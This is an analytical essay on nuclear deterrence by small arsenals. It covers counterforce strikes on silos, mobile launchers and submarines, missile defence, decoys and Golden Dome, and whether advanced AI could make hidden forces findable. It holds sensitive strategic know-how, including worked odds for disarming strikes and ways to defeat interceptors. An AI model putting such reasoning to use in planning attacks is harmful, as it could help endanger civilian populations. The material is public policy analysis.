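Economic pressure is even harder to answer with nuclear weapons, because the harm builds slowly and the target can usually survive it. India suspended a treaty on sharing the Indus rivers the day after the Pahalgam attack. Pakistan warned that it would treat any diversion of the water as an act of war, but it did not go to war over the suspension itself. A threat to fight over physically diverting the water, which could endanger Pakistan's food supply, is more credible than a threat to fight over the treaty's suspension.

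A country can also fall far behind without anyone attacking it. The Soviet Union had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they could not repair its economy or hold its republics together. A few dozen warheads are unlikely to protect a smaller country from economic decline either.

The table below rates the strength of the evidence that small nuclear powers deter each kind of harm, not how well deterrence works. No rating is "strong", because there are few small nuclear powers and their enemies usually had other reasons for restraint.

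| Harm | Evidence that a small arsenal deters it | Best support | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack | Moderate | No nuclear state has suffered one; Kennedy hesitated in 1961 over a few Soviet missiles | No state without nuclear weapons has suffered one since 1945 either |
| Conquest | Moderate | Nobody has conquered a nuclear state; India has not invaded Pakistan since 1998 | Conquest has become rare, and few stronger states have wanted it |
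| Forced regime change | Weak to moderate | Governments fell in Iraq and Libya but not in North Korea | North Korea also has artillery near Seoul and Chinese protection |
| Limited strikes | Weak | India has chosen its targets carefully | India struck Pakistan in 2016, 2019 and 2025 |
| Sanctions | None | No clear case | North Korea's weapons brought sanctions on it |
| Economic eclipse | None | No clear case | The Soviet Union collapsed with a huge arsenal |

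## Could a stronger state destroy or intercept a small arsenal with existing means?

The evidence that small arsenals deter nuclear attack and conquest comes from decades in which stronger states could rarely be sure of destroying them. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that accurate missiles and better sensors are ending that period. Missile defence could add to a weak state's problem, because interceptors that could not stop a full attack might stop the few missiles left after a first strike.

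### How each kind of weapon survives

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or owning so many that an enemy cannot destroy them all, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary of their 2017 article. A small nuclear power can't rely on numbers, so it depends on hardening its weapons or hiding them.

| Weapon | Main protection | What an attacker needs | When it is most exposed |
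|---|---|---|---|
| Missile in a silo | Concrete and steel | Accurate warheads | Always, because the silo cannot move |
| Mobile missile | Movement and concealment | The launcher's current position, and a weapon that arrives before it moves | In its garrison in peacetime |
| Submarine | The open ocean | Continuous contact with every boat on patrol | In port, or on its way out |
| Aircraft | Taking off in time, or scattering to other airfields | Surprise | On the ground; later it must also get past air defences |

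Mobile missiles are much safer when forces are on high alert. Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime Russia and China keep their launchers in garrison, where a surprise attack could easily destroy them. In a crisis, crews would drive them out onto roads and into shelters. A submarine on patrol is hard to find even in peacetime, but Britain needs four submarines to keep one at sea.

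Russia has silos, mobile missiles, submarines and bombers. An attacker would have to defeat all of them at almost the same time, using different techniques for each, and a failure against any one could be disastrous. Small nuclear powers rarely have such a mix, because each type of weapon needs its own bases, factories, crews and tests, even if the state buys only a few. Britain depends on a single submarine at sea, and North Korea depends mainly on mobile missiles in a country slightly smaller than England. An opponent of such a state can spend years studying the main method that protects its weapons.

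### Accurate warheads against silos

*The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) used a simple model of a nuclear exchange to test whether the United States could destroy Russia's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. Lieber and Press chose Russia because it was the hardest case. According to Mother Jones (2006), the simulated attack destroyed the whole Russian arsenal even though the model assumed that American weapons would be less accurate and reliable than planners should expect. Lieber and Press wrote in a companion article, *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike.

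The result depended on catching Russian forces at low readiness. *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (2006), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, described the argument as convincing at first sight but stressed that it was a strong claim, because the United States would have to destroy every launcher. Lieber and Press replied to their critics in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), pointing out that analysts had used the same kind of model during the Cold War to show that a disarming strike was impossible.

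According to their 2017 article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and better navigation and guidance have since raised that to about 90 per cent. At the old figure, an attacker would have needed around 25 warheads to be 90 per cent sure of destroying one silo. The table shows what the new figure implies if each warhead succeeds or fails independently.

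| Warheads per silo | Chance of destroying each silo | Chance that none of 200 survives | Chance that none of 10 survives |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 90% | almost 0% | 35% |
| 2 | 99% | 13% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82% | 99% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 98% | 99.9% |

A country with ten missiles in silos could lose them all to about thirty warheads, unless it launched them on warning of an attack or the attacker's missiles shared a fault. Silos give a small force almost no protection against the United States, though they can still make an attacker use up warheads.

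The attacker would probably have to use nuclear weapons. Lieber and Press compared the largest American conventional bomb for buried targets, which has the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the lowest setting of a B61 nuclear bomb, about 300 tons. The nuclear bomb's destructive radius is about 4.5 times as large, so it could still destroy a launcher if bad weather or jamming made the strike less accurate, or if the launcher had moved a short distance. They argue that low-yield bombs exploded in the air would cause little fallout and far fewer deaths than Cold War attacks would have. Even so, the president who ordered the attack would be the first leader since 1945 to use nuclear weapons in war, perhaps near an ally's border.

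### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines and missiles

Hiding weapons has protected small forces better than encasing them in concrete, but Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that most scholars have overrated concealment. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missile submarines had to enter the Atlantic to bring the United States within range. Their route ran between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where American listening devices on the seabed could pick up their noise from hundreds of miles away. American submarines then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol, and so closely that at least three collided with Soviet boats in 1970 alone. At times during the Cold War, the Americans trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

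Tracking Soviet submarines became harder in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union built missiles that could hit America from waters near Soviet ports. The US Navy bought new equipment to search those waters too. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt "very comfortable" about his ability to seriously damage the Soviet submarine force at short notice. A small power with a few noisy submarines and short-range missiles would be at least as vulnerable as the Soviet Union was before it had the longer-range missiles. A country with quiet submarines and long-range missiles, such as France, is much less vulnerable.

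In 1985, after the Soviet Union deployed a truck-mounted intercontinental missile, President Reagan ordered urgent work on attacking mobile targets. American agencies intercepted radio messages, studied satellite pictures to learn where the heavy launchers could drive, and paid for a stealthy drone, which they cancelled when the Cold War ended. Long and Green think these efforts had some success. But much of the evidence is secret, and the official history they rely on has two pages on the subject blacked out. They take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked on any particular date.

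According to that history, the goal was to be able to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the Soviet mobile force. This would have saved many American lives in an all-out war, but it falls far short of a disarming strike. If a small state has ten mobile launchers and the attacker has a 75 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all ten is only 6 per cent.

### The failed hunt for Iraqi missiles

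During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired conventionally armed Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from truck launchers. The United States and its allies controlled the air and flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers, but they could not confirm destroying a single mobile launcher. Iraq kept firing until the last days of the war.

Long and Green call the Scud hunt a poor analogy, though many analysts cite it as proof that mobile missiles are safe. The Americans had not mapped the launch sites and hiding places before the war, as they had tried to do for years in the Soviet Union. They were using conventionally armed aircraft, which need a much more exact target position than nuclear missiles do. Pilots also took few risks, because a Scud could not reach the United States and did little damage where it landed. A Scud also weighs less than half as much as the Soviet truck-mounted missile,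 so it is easier to move and harder to spot.

Long and Green's last reason helps attackers less than it might seem to, since much of North Korea's force consists of shorter-range missiles rather than huge intercontinental ones. They also note that the Iraqis sent their orders by landline or courier, which left little for the Americans to intercept. They doubt a nuclear state would accept such slow communications, but a frightened government might let its crews fire without further orders, and North Korea's law on automatic retaliation suggests that Kim has at least thought about it.

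American sensors have improved greatly since 1991. Stealthy drones can watch a country with weak air defences for hours, computers can combine intercepted signals within moments, and small ground sensors can detect passing vehicles. Lieber and Press also list artificial intelligence among the technologies that help the side searching for weapons. But a drone of the type Long and Green consider most important crashed in Iran in 2011.

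The weaker state can respond cheaply by keeping launchers in tunnels, sending crews out at irregular times, limiting their use of radio and building dummy vehicles. Suppose it has ten launchers and forty convincing dummies. At three warheads per target, an attacker that cannot tell the launchers from the dummies needs 150 warheads instead of 30. The United States has enough warheads for that, so dummies alone would not save the force, but a president would weigh 150 nuclear explosions very differently from 30. Keeping a launcher in a tunnel the attacker does not know about costs the weaker state less than building dummies and helps it more, since the attacker would not target it.

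Lieber and Press concede that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy with enough time and motivation. But they expect weak states to struggle, because the strongest powers will keep buying drones, satellites and accurate weapons for ordinary wars. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas dispute how general the trend is. In *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2019), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, they objected that the 2017 article gave no valid technical grounds for thinking American missile submarines had become vulnerable. That objection offers less reassurance to a state without such submarines.

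### Forty-four interceptors

If a few missiles survived a first strike on North Korea, the United States could try to shoot them down. Its main defence against intercontinental missiles is 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each releases a "kill vehicle" that is meant to hit the warhead in space, during the 20 to 30 minutes the warhead spends coasting towards its target. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999.

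Firing several interceptors at each warhead improves the odds of stopping it. If the shots are independent, the chance that four all miss is 0.45^4, or about 4 per cent. At four shots per warhead, the defence can cover 11 warheads and has about a 63 per cent chance (0.96^11) of stopping them all.

| Interceptors per warhead | Warheads covered | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
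|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 8 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 4 | 11 | 0.45 | 37% |
| 2 | 22 | 4.5 | 99% |
| 1 | 44 | 20 | almost 100% |

On these figures, the defence would have a good chance of stopping a handful of warheads but almost no chance of stopping every one of 22. Twenty tests are too few to measure the success rate precisely, however, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32 to 77 per cent. The chance that at least one of 11 warheads gets through would be 93 per cent at the low end of that range and 3 per cent at the high end.

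The test conditions suggest that 55 per cent may be too high for a war. The operators knew when the target would appear, and in every successful test the sun lit it brightly against a dark background. Only two tests used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile, and none involved several attacking missiles at once. The 20 tests also used three kinds of kill vehicle with different records, so the newest interceptors may be better or worse than the average.

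Interceptors are also unlikely to fail independently. Their kill vehicles may share a design flaw, and four interceptors that steer towards the same wrong object will all miss the warhead. Adding more interceptors of the same kind does not remove this risk, just as adding more missiles of the same kind does not remove it for a small arsenal with a shared fault.

### What decoys do to the odds

Space has no air to slow light objects down, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The attacker can release many balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. The kill vehicle's sensors show all of them as points of light until the last few seconds. If the defenders cannot tell which balloon holds the warhead, they have to shoot at all of them.

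Suppose North Korea fires five missiles, each carrying one warhead and no decoys. The United States could fire eight or nine interceptors at each warhead, and the chance of at least one getting through would be about 0.5 per cent. If each missile also releases nine convincing decoys, the defence faces 50 objects with 44 interceptors. It can fire at most one at each object, leaving six with none. The chance that at least one warhead gets through rises to 97 per cent, even though the number of warheads is the same. The current interceptors cost about $70 million each, and the planned replacements will cost more than $500 million each.

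Nobody outside North Korea knows whether its missiles carry working decoys. In 1999, American intelligence agencies expected new missile powers to have simple decoys by the time they tested intercontinental missiles, and thought Russia and China would probably be willing to sell the technology. Sankaran and Fetter, two defence analysts, say the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency has not shown that its missile defence system can defeat decoys that cost very little compared with the missiles. Fetter also belonged to the physicists' study group, so this judgement is not independent of the group's.

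The physicists expect the defence to remain unreliable against all but the simplest attacks for 15 years. The Missile Defense Agency disputed the first edition's findings, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022). The Pentagon's independent testing office takes a middle position, saying the system has shown it can stop a small number of missiles that carry simple countermeasures. The government plans to add 21 interceptors, and the Navy could contribute hundreds of smaller ones on its ships. One of these smaller interceptors hit a long-range target near Hawaii in 2020 under favourable conditions, but decoys that deceive the larger interceptors could deceive them too.

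An Atlantic Council analysis argues that even an imperfect defence is worth having, because allies may doubt that the United States would take risks for them if it were unwilling to protect itself from North Korea. This is a reasonable argument for buying some interceptors, but the existing ones still aren't good enough for a president to rely on when starting a nuclear war.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome. It is supposed to include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in their first few minutes of flight, while their engines are burning and before they release any decoys. No country has deployed such a system.

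Satellites in low orbit keep moving, so most of them are over the wrong part of the world at any given moment. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) explains how to calculate the number required. North Korea's liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 burns for about 289 seconds. If the defenders take 45 seconds to detect it and decide to fire, the interceptor has 244 seconds left. At 4 kilometres per second, it has to start within about 980 kilometres of the missile. Russia's solid-fuelled Topol burns for only 186 seconds, which reduces the distance to about 560 kilometres and shrinks the area one satellite can cover by two-thirds.

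The American Physical Society study estimates that the United States would need at least 400 space-based interceptors to defend against a single Hwasong-15, and at least 1,600 against a single solid-fuel Hwasong-18. Ten Hwasong-18s launched together would require about 16,000. These figures assume that the system fires almost automatically. About a fifth of the satellites would fall out of orbit or fail each year, so for each extra Hwasong-18 the United States would have to launch 1,600 satellites and then replace 320 of them annually. The cost-exchange ratio, which compares what the defender must spend to counter a weapon with what the attacker paid for it, is therefore extremely unfavourable to the United States.

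General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, estimates that it will cost about $185 billion through 2035. According to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*, the Congressional Budget Office put the cost of a system that fully met Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years, and Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026. The first stage, due by 2028, will mostly connect and upgrade equipment that the armed forces already own. It is meant to deter a limited attack by a country like North Korea or a strike on American leaders. Newer technology is due in 2035.

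The space interceptors are in doubt. The budget office thinks they alone could cost more than $700 billion, and Guetlein has said he will not go ahead with them if they are unaffordable, according to Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*, a Romanian report based on Bloomberg's. The Democrats, who will control Congress from January 2027, are sceptical. Senate appropriators had already cut the request for fiscal 2027 from $17.5 billion to $9.4 billion, which the Cato Institute welcomed in *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*.

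North Korea will keep building up its arsenal while the United States builds its defenses. In *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego (2026) expect that the country may soon be able to launch 20 intercontinental missiles with several warheads each. By the ratio in the physicists' study, which Lamb and Grego also led, stopping 20 Hwasong-18s fired together would require about 32,000 interceptors, three times the number of satellites in the Starlink internet network.

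### How close is a disarming strike?

Whether a stronger state could destroy or intercept North Korea's arsenal depends on whose cities it wants to protect. The table below uses the earlier example of ten intercontinental missiles and fifty shorter-range ones, half of which work. The 96 per cent figure assumes four interceptors per warhead and no decoys. The table treats all failures as independent.

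| Chance of destroying each launcher | US hit, if interceptors fail completely | US hit, if they stop 96% of warheads | South Korea or Japan hit, with no interception |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 74% | 5% | over 99% |
| 90% | 40% | 2% | 92% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.2% | 22% |

Nobody outside a few governments knows which row is closest to the truth. If the United States can destroy nine out of ten launchers and North Korea has no good decoys, the United States might already have a 98 per cent chance of protecting its own cities. But North Korea would probably still destroy a city in South Korea or Japan. Even if local defences stopped half of the warheads, the risk of losing a city there would be 72 per cent in the middle row.

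Britain, France and China are harder targets. To disarm Britain or France, an attacker would have to find a quiet submarine. China now has more than 100 missiles in silos and over 100 mobile launchers. Pakistan's force is more exposed, though India has far fewer means of destroying it than the United States would.

A strike would also work best when tensions are low and North Korea's launchers may be in their garrisons, but an American president would then have no reason to order one. A crisis might provide a reason, but by then the crews could have scattered. Moving American forces into place or evacuating civilians from Seoul would also warn them.

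The stronger state cannot rehearse the whole operation, so its leaders would have to trust an estimate that depends on secret intelligence, untested interceptors and the behaviour of frightened enemy officers. Waiting has usually been the safer choice. Kennedy passed up the opportunity to strike in 1961 because he was not sure of destroying a very small force, and Wu thinks a few mobile missiles gave China the same protection in the 1970s.

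Waiting would look less safe during a war. Lieber and Press expect a weak government that is losing to a superpower to consider firing first, since its leaders may otherwise face prison or death. Fear of a nuclear attack could lead a president to strike the arsenal at odds he would refuse in peacetime. No president has yet faced that choice, so past examples of restraint come from crises in which the United States could still avoid war.

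## Would superhuman AI make small arsenals easy to find and stop?

Small arsenals deter stronger states today largely because those states can't be sure of finding every mobile launcher and submarine, and because their interceptors are scarce, expensive and easy to fool. Superhuman AI, a hypothetical system that outperforms the best human experts at most intellectual work, including military research, might weaken all these protections. Some could fail before such a system exists, because parts of the attacker's task need only better versions of existing AI.

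### Analysis, invention and production

AI could help an attacker learn more from the satellite pictures, radio signals and sonar recordings it already collects. It could also speed up the invention of new sensors and defences, or make existing kinds of satellites, drones and interceptors cheap enough to buy in enormous numbers.

| | Better analysis of existing data | Faster invention | Cheaper mass production |
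|---|---|---|---|
| AI it needs | Improved versions of today's systems | Probably superhuman, if human experts have missed the answer | Reliable AI engineers, not necessarily superhuman |
| Main limit | Sensors may never have recorded the target | Experiments and sea trials | Factories, testing and rocket launches |
| Weapons most at risk | Mobile launchers | Submarines | Missiles in flight, mobile launchers |
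| Would the weaker state notice? | Probably not | Perhaps not before trials begin | Yes |

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that rivals might never learn of a major advance in American intelligence analysis, whereas they could hardly miss new sensors deployed across an ocean or a vast missile defence. A weak state could therefore lose much of its protection to better American software without knowing it.

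Superhuman ability matters most where finding weapons requires a new invention. Engineers already know how to build radar satellites, and analysts know what a missile truck looks like. But nobody has publicly shown how to find a quiet submarine across an ocean, and an AI no better than today's experts might not work out how either.

### Picking launchers out of the data

Better analysis of intelligence is the most immediate threat to mobile launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States already collects more pictures and signals than its analysts can examine. Programmers can also train a recognition system on pictures of launchers in public parades.

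Suppose a country has 60 launchers and 100,000 other heavy vehicles. A program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher. It will flag about 59 launchers and 100 other vehicles. A program that makes a tenth as many of these mistakes would give the attacker 90 fewer false targets. But with a 99 per cent chance of recognising each launcher, the chance of recognising all 60 is still only 55 per cent. If recognition improves to 99.9 per cent, that chance rises to 94 per cent.

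These figures are invented, and they assume that every vehicle is in view and that the chance of finding one launcher doesn't depend on whether the others are found. Real launchers sit in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and crews move them in short bursts at night. No program can recognise a truck that no sensor has recorded. If all the crews use the same kind of netting, the program may miss every launcher or, once it can recognise the netting, find them all.

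AI can also shorten the delay between taking a picture and acting on it. The area where a moving launcher might be grows with the square of the time since the last sighting. Cutting the delay from thirty minutes to three therefore shrinks the area a hundredfold, if the crew keeps driving and the satellites pass often enough.

### Pimpale's argument from cost

Watching every road that closely would take a great many satellites. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike has been impossible so far because of expense more than physics, and that AI could remove the expense. His argument has four steps.

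1. Much of the cost of aerospace equipment pays for intellectual work, such as engineering, contracts and compliance. By the mid-2030s AI could do most of this work, even without progress in robotics.
2. A country with a large AI lead could then develop and build military hardware for about a tenth of what it costs now, while its rival's costs stayed the same.
3. The cost-exchange ratio, which has favoured the state that wants to retaliate, would turn against it. Each new missile would cost more than the means of stopping it.
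4. The leading state could afford radar and laser satellites to look for submarines and launchers, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop whatever survived.

In the longer essay behind this article, Pimpale puts the number of orbiting interceptors at about 100,000. He thinks a state could be ready two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The AI he has in mind works around the clock and faster than people, but need not be superhuman.

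He illustrates the third step with a missile that costs $1 million. If stopping it takes a $10 million interceptor, a weak state that spends $100 million on 100 more missiles forces its rival to spend $1 billion. If interceptors fall to $100,000 each, the rival can stop the same missiles for $10 million, and the weak state would run out of money first even if the two were equally rich.

But a defence usually needs more than one interceptor for each missile. The table applies Pimpale's two prices to the requirements in the American Physical Society's study and the earlier examples.

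| Interceptors needed for each extra $1 million missile | Cost at $10 million each | Cost at $100,000 each |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1, if it never misses | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| 4, to allow for misses | $40 million | $0.4 million |
| 40, if the missile also releases nine convincing decoys | $400 million | $4 million |
| 1,600 in orbit, for a solid-fuel Hwasong-18 | $16 billion | $160 million |

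Even after a hundredfold fall in price, the defence pays more than the attacker in the last two rows. AI might help by telling decoys from warheads, which would bring the costs in the third row closer to those in the second. It would not change the last row much, because satellites in low orbit will still spend most of their time over the wrong part of the world. Faster interceptors could each cover a larger area, but they would probably be heavier.

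### Would costs fall that far?

Pimpale supports his first step with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on building and launching rockets.

If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51 per cent of their costs. This assumption is generous, since the research budgets also pay for propellant, hardware and test sites. In the same proportions, a $10 million interceptor would cost $3.1 million to $5.1 million, which is still too much to win a race against $1 million missiles. To reach the tenfold saving that Pimpale forecasts, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. To reach the $100,000 interceptor in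 his example, it would have to fall by 97 or 98 per cent.

He replies that production costs also include intellectual work, some of it done by suppliers and built into their prices. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for development and testing, and manufacturers spread that cost over very few units. He expects even larger savings on military equipment, because it needs more paperwork and staff with security clearances.

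Large orders would bring down such prices even without AI. If an interceptor costs $100 million to develop, that adds $10 million to the price of each when the government buys ten and $10,000 when it buys ten thousand. A $100,000 interceptor is therefore more plausible than the company accounts suggest, but much of the saving would come from the size of the order. Both companies are still developing new rockets, whereas a factory that makes thousands of identical interceptors should spend a smaller share of its budget on research, which leaves AI less to save there.

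Pimpale also cites a ranking of industries by exposure to AI, which puts aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile, close to real estate. The ranking measures how much of an industry's work overlaps with what AI can do, not how much cheaper its products would become.

The time needed for physical testing will probably shrink more slowly than the time needed for office work. Pimpale accepts that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for experiments, an instance of what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If experiments take up a fifth of a project's time and AI reduces the rest to nothing, the project finishes only five times faster. Better simulation could replace some experiments, but engineers still have to check the simulation against real hardware.

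The argument is least detailed on factories and rockets, for which he gives no figures. If each orbiting interceptor and its satellite weighed 500 kilograms together, the 100,000 he imagines would weigh 50,000 tonnes. A rocket that carries 100 tonnes would need 500 launches to put them in orbit, or about five a week for two years. Replacing a fifth of them each year, the rate in the physicists' study, would take another 100 launches a year. A rich country might manage this, but its rivals could track the buildup by counting the launches.

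### Why submarines are harder to find

Radar barely penetrates seawater and light does not travel far in it, so navies listen for submarines. Quiet boats make very little sound, and shipping makes the oceans noisier every year. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) examines whether better sensors, drones and computers could overcome these difficulties, and expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years.

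Tom Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, first raises the problem of false alarms. A search system may have to decide thousands or millions of times an hour whether it is hearing a submarine or noise. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 10,000 produces 100 false alarms an hour. Operators can make the system less sensitive, but then it will miss the faintest submarines.

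False alarms also ruin tracking, in which a program links separate detections into a submarine's likely path. With too many false alarms, the program plots paths for submarines that don't exist and loses track of real ones. Above a certain density of false alarms, which depends on the system, it can fail even with unlimited computing power. This limit is the strongest technical reason to doubt that superhuman analysis alone would expose submarines. The argument is weaker if superhuman AI can also invent better sensors, which could produce fewer false alarms.

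Moving targets are hard to find even with perfect sensors, because a submarine can slip into an area that the hunters have already searched. Stefanick calculates that ten attack submarines looking for five missile submarines would have a 77 per cent chance of finding all five in 180 days, but only about a 10 per cent chance in 60. Both figures fit the standard formula for a random search, in which the chance of finding one submarine within *t* days is

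1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)

with *T*, the average time needed to find it, equal to 60 days. The formula can then show what faster searching would achieve.

| Speed of search | One particular submarine in 60 days | All five in 60 days | All five in a week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| As in Stefanick's example | 63% | 10% | almost 0% |
| Three times as fast | 95% | 77% | 0.2% |
| Ten times as fast | almost 100% | almost 100% | 15% |

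A tenfold improvement would greatly increase the chances of success in a two-month search, but finding every submarine in a week would still be unlikely. The formula overstates the hunters' chances because it ignores false alarms and counts a submarine as found even if they lose it again, while an attacker would have to know where all five were at the same moment. American patrol areas are also about ten times as large as the protected home waters of Russian and Chinese submarines, so searching them ten times as fast would only give the hunters the odds in the first row.

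### Satellites, lasers and undersea drones

Pimpale suggests looking for submarines from space. A moving submarine can leave a faint wake on the surface, which radar satellites can sometimes detect through cloud and at night. Laser satellites might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface if the sky is clear.

Stefanick agrees that radar can detect wakes under the right conditions, but the signal fades sharply when the wind is strong or the submarine is deep and slow, as missile submarines on patrol usually are. He estimates that a laser satellite would need about 2,000 pulses a second and 2 kilowatts of power, a fifth of the minimum for a laser weapon. Clouds cover the Taiwan Strait 50 to nearly 80 per cent of the time and would interrupt tracking whenever they appeared. Any other object about ten metres across would cause a false contact.

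Cheap satellites would help somewhat in the search for submarines, because a larger constellation would pass over the same patch of sea more often and catch more gaps in the cloud. But adding radar satellites would not help find a submarine too deep for their radar to detect. More satellites would be much more useful against launchers on land.

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only briefly, and relies on underwater drones to follow them. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes swarms of AI-coordinated drones that might one day stalk submarines on patrol. Pimpale expects AI research to make such drones much better at operating on their own. Stefanick thinks this improvement will take longer for drones that hunt submarines far from home than for those that guard nearby waters. Small drones also can't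 keep moving for months, as nuclear-powered submarines can. To share what they hear, drones have to transmit, which may give them away.

Drones are easier to use near home, where their owner can recharge them and connect them to shore, so Stefanick expects them to help China and Russia protect their submarines more than they help the United States find those submarines. If a defender's sensors find hunters three times as fast as the hunters find submarines, a hunter has a three in four chance of being found before it finds a submarine. Hudson Institute analysts Clark and Walton warn that Russian and Chinese sensor networks could already hinder American submarines near those countries' coasts. A poor country with a short coast and few sensors would benefit much less.

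Other writers disagree about how much AI will add. An article from City St George's, a London university, argues that every improvement in AI modelling and computing power shrinks the natural obstacles to finding submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, finds that AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, is the only technology in this debate that can improve detection, and then only gradually. Sanchez considers it highly unlikely that a real threat to missile submarines will appear in the coming decades. Cote (2019), in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, stresses that how easily submarines can be found depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

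### A century of science in a decade

Forecasters looking decades ahead usually assume that science will advance at about its past speed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. The following decade would then produce about a century's worth of discoveries. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. In this scenario, before the last one was first deployed, the science would already be 50 years ahead of what planners had expected by the end of its life.

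This is a scenario, not a finding. Pruet and colleagues avoid predictions and say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to extrapolate from them. They mention early promise in using AI to look for higher-temperature superconductors, which could make very sensitive magnetic sensors more practical, but report no confirmed breakthrough.

AI could speed up development tenfold only if the work it can't hurry, such as sea trials, takes up no more than a tenth of the present development time (Amdahl's law). Faster science may also reach physical limits sooner. For example, a submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive would detect it only about ten times as far away, even without background noise.

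The scenario is still a useful test of the reassuring forecasts. If science moved ten times as fast, the 20 years of safety that Stefanick forecasts could shrink to two. He also assumes that the United States, China and Russia will improve their technology at roughly the same pace, and a large AI lead would break that assumption. His forecast that defenders will keep up might be wrong even if the limits he describes on tracking still hold.

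### Decoys, netting and the need to find everything

Defenders don't always need advanced technology to keep up. Lalwani suggested dummy launchers and netting over roads, and Winter-Levy pointed out in the same 80,000 Hours interview that a navy can play a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Driving mobile launchers faster would enlarge the area an attacker has to search. States can also stage missile tests with misleading decoys, so that an opponent trains its interceptors' software on bad data.

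AI can also improve deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that the RAND researcher Edward Geist thinks AI may work as a "fog of war machine". But Pimpale argues that the side with better AI will answer each countermeasure faster than its rival can invent the next. He is probably right about countermeasures that depend on clever design, such as false radio signals. His argument is less convincing for tunnels, because an attacker who knows exactly how a tunnel hides a truck still has to find out whether the truck is inside.

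An attacker's odds also fall if it must destroy several kinds of weapon at once. If it has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all the silos, and the same chance against the mobile launchers and against the submarines, its chance of destroying everything is about 86 per cent, assuming the three outcomes are independent. AI-assisted attacks on command networks might delay a response, but Winter-Levy considers their effect especially hard to judge, and backup systems or standing orders could still let crews retaliate.

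Superhuman AI could simulate a strike on a small arsenal far better than any general staff, but the simulations would still depend on what the attacker knew about hidden weapons and secret procedures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open dangerous periods before defenders adapted. Their objection is strongest when the defender has a few years' notice.

### What AI had publicly done by late 2026

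By late 2026, no published test had shown AI tracking a quiet missile submarine across an ocean, finding all of a country's hidden launchers, or making an interceptor a hundred times cheaper. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, says there is not yet enough evidence for an empirical assessment because armed forces have barely begun to use modern AI in their nuclear systems.

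The public evidence covers only smaller parts of the task. Stefanick reports that neural networks, the kind of software behind most modern AI, can classify sonar signals better than older methods when they have enough training data, and that they work best when combined with knowledge of ocean physics. They still do worse as signals get fainter. The Pentagon cleared his article for release in February 2024, so it is weak evidence about later systems, but Sanchez also found only gradual gains two years later.

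AI has made more progress in fields other than undersea science. Pimpale cites its mature use in programming, its discoveries in mathematics and physics, and early work in electrical engineering and three-dimensional design. These examples support his claim that AI can take over some engineering work, but it is still conjecture that AI could take a new interceptor through testing and into mass production, or speed up undersea science tenfold.

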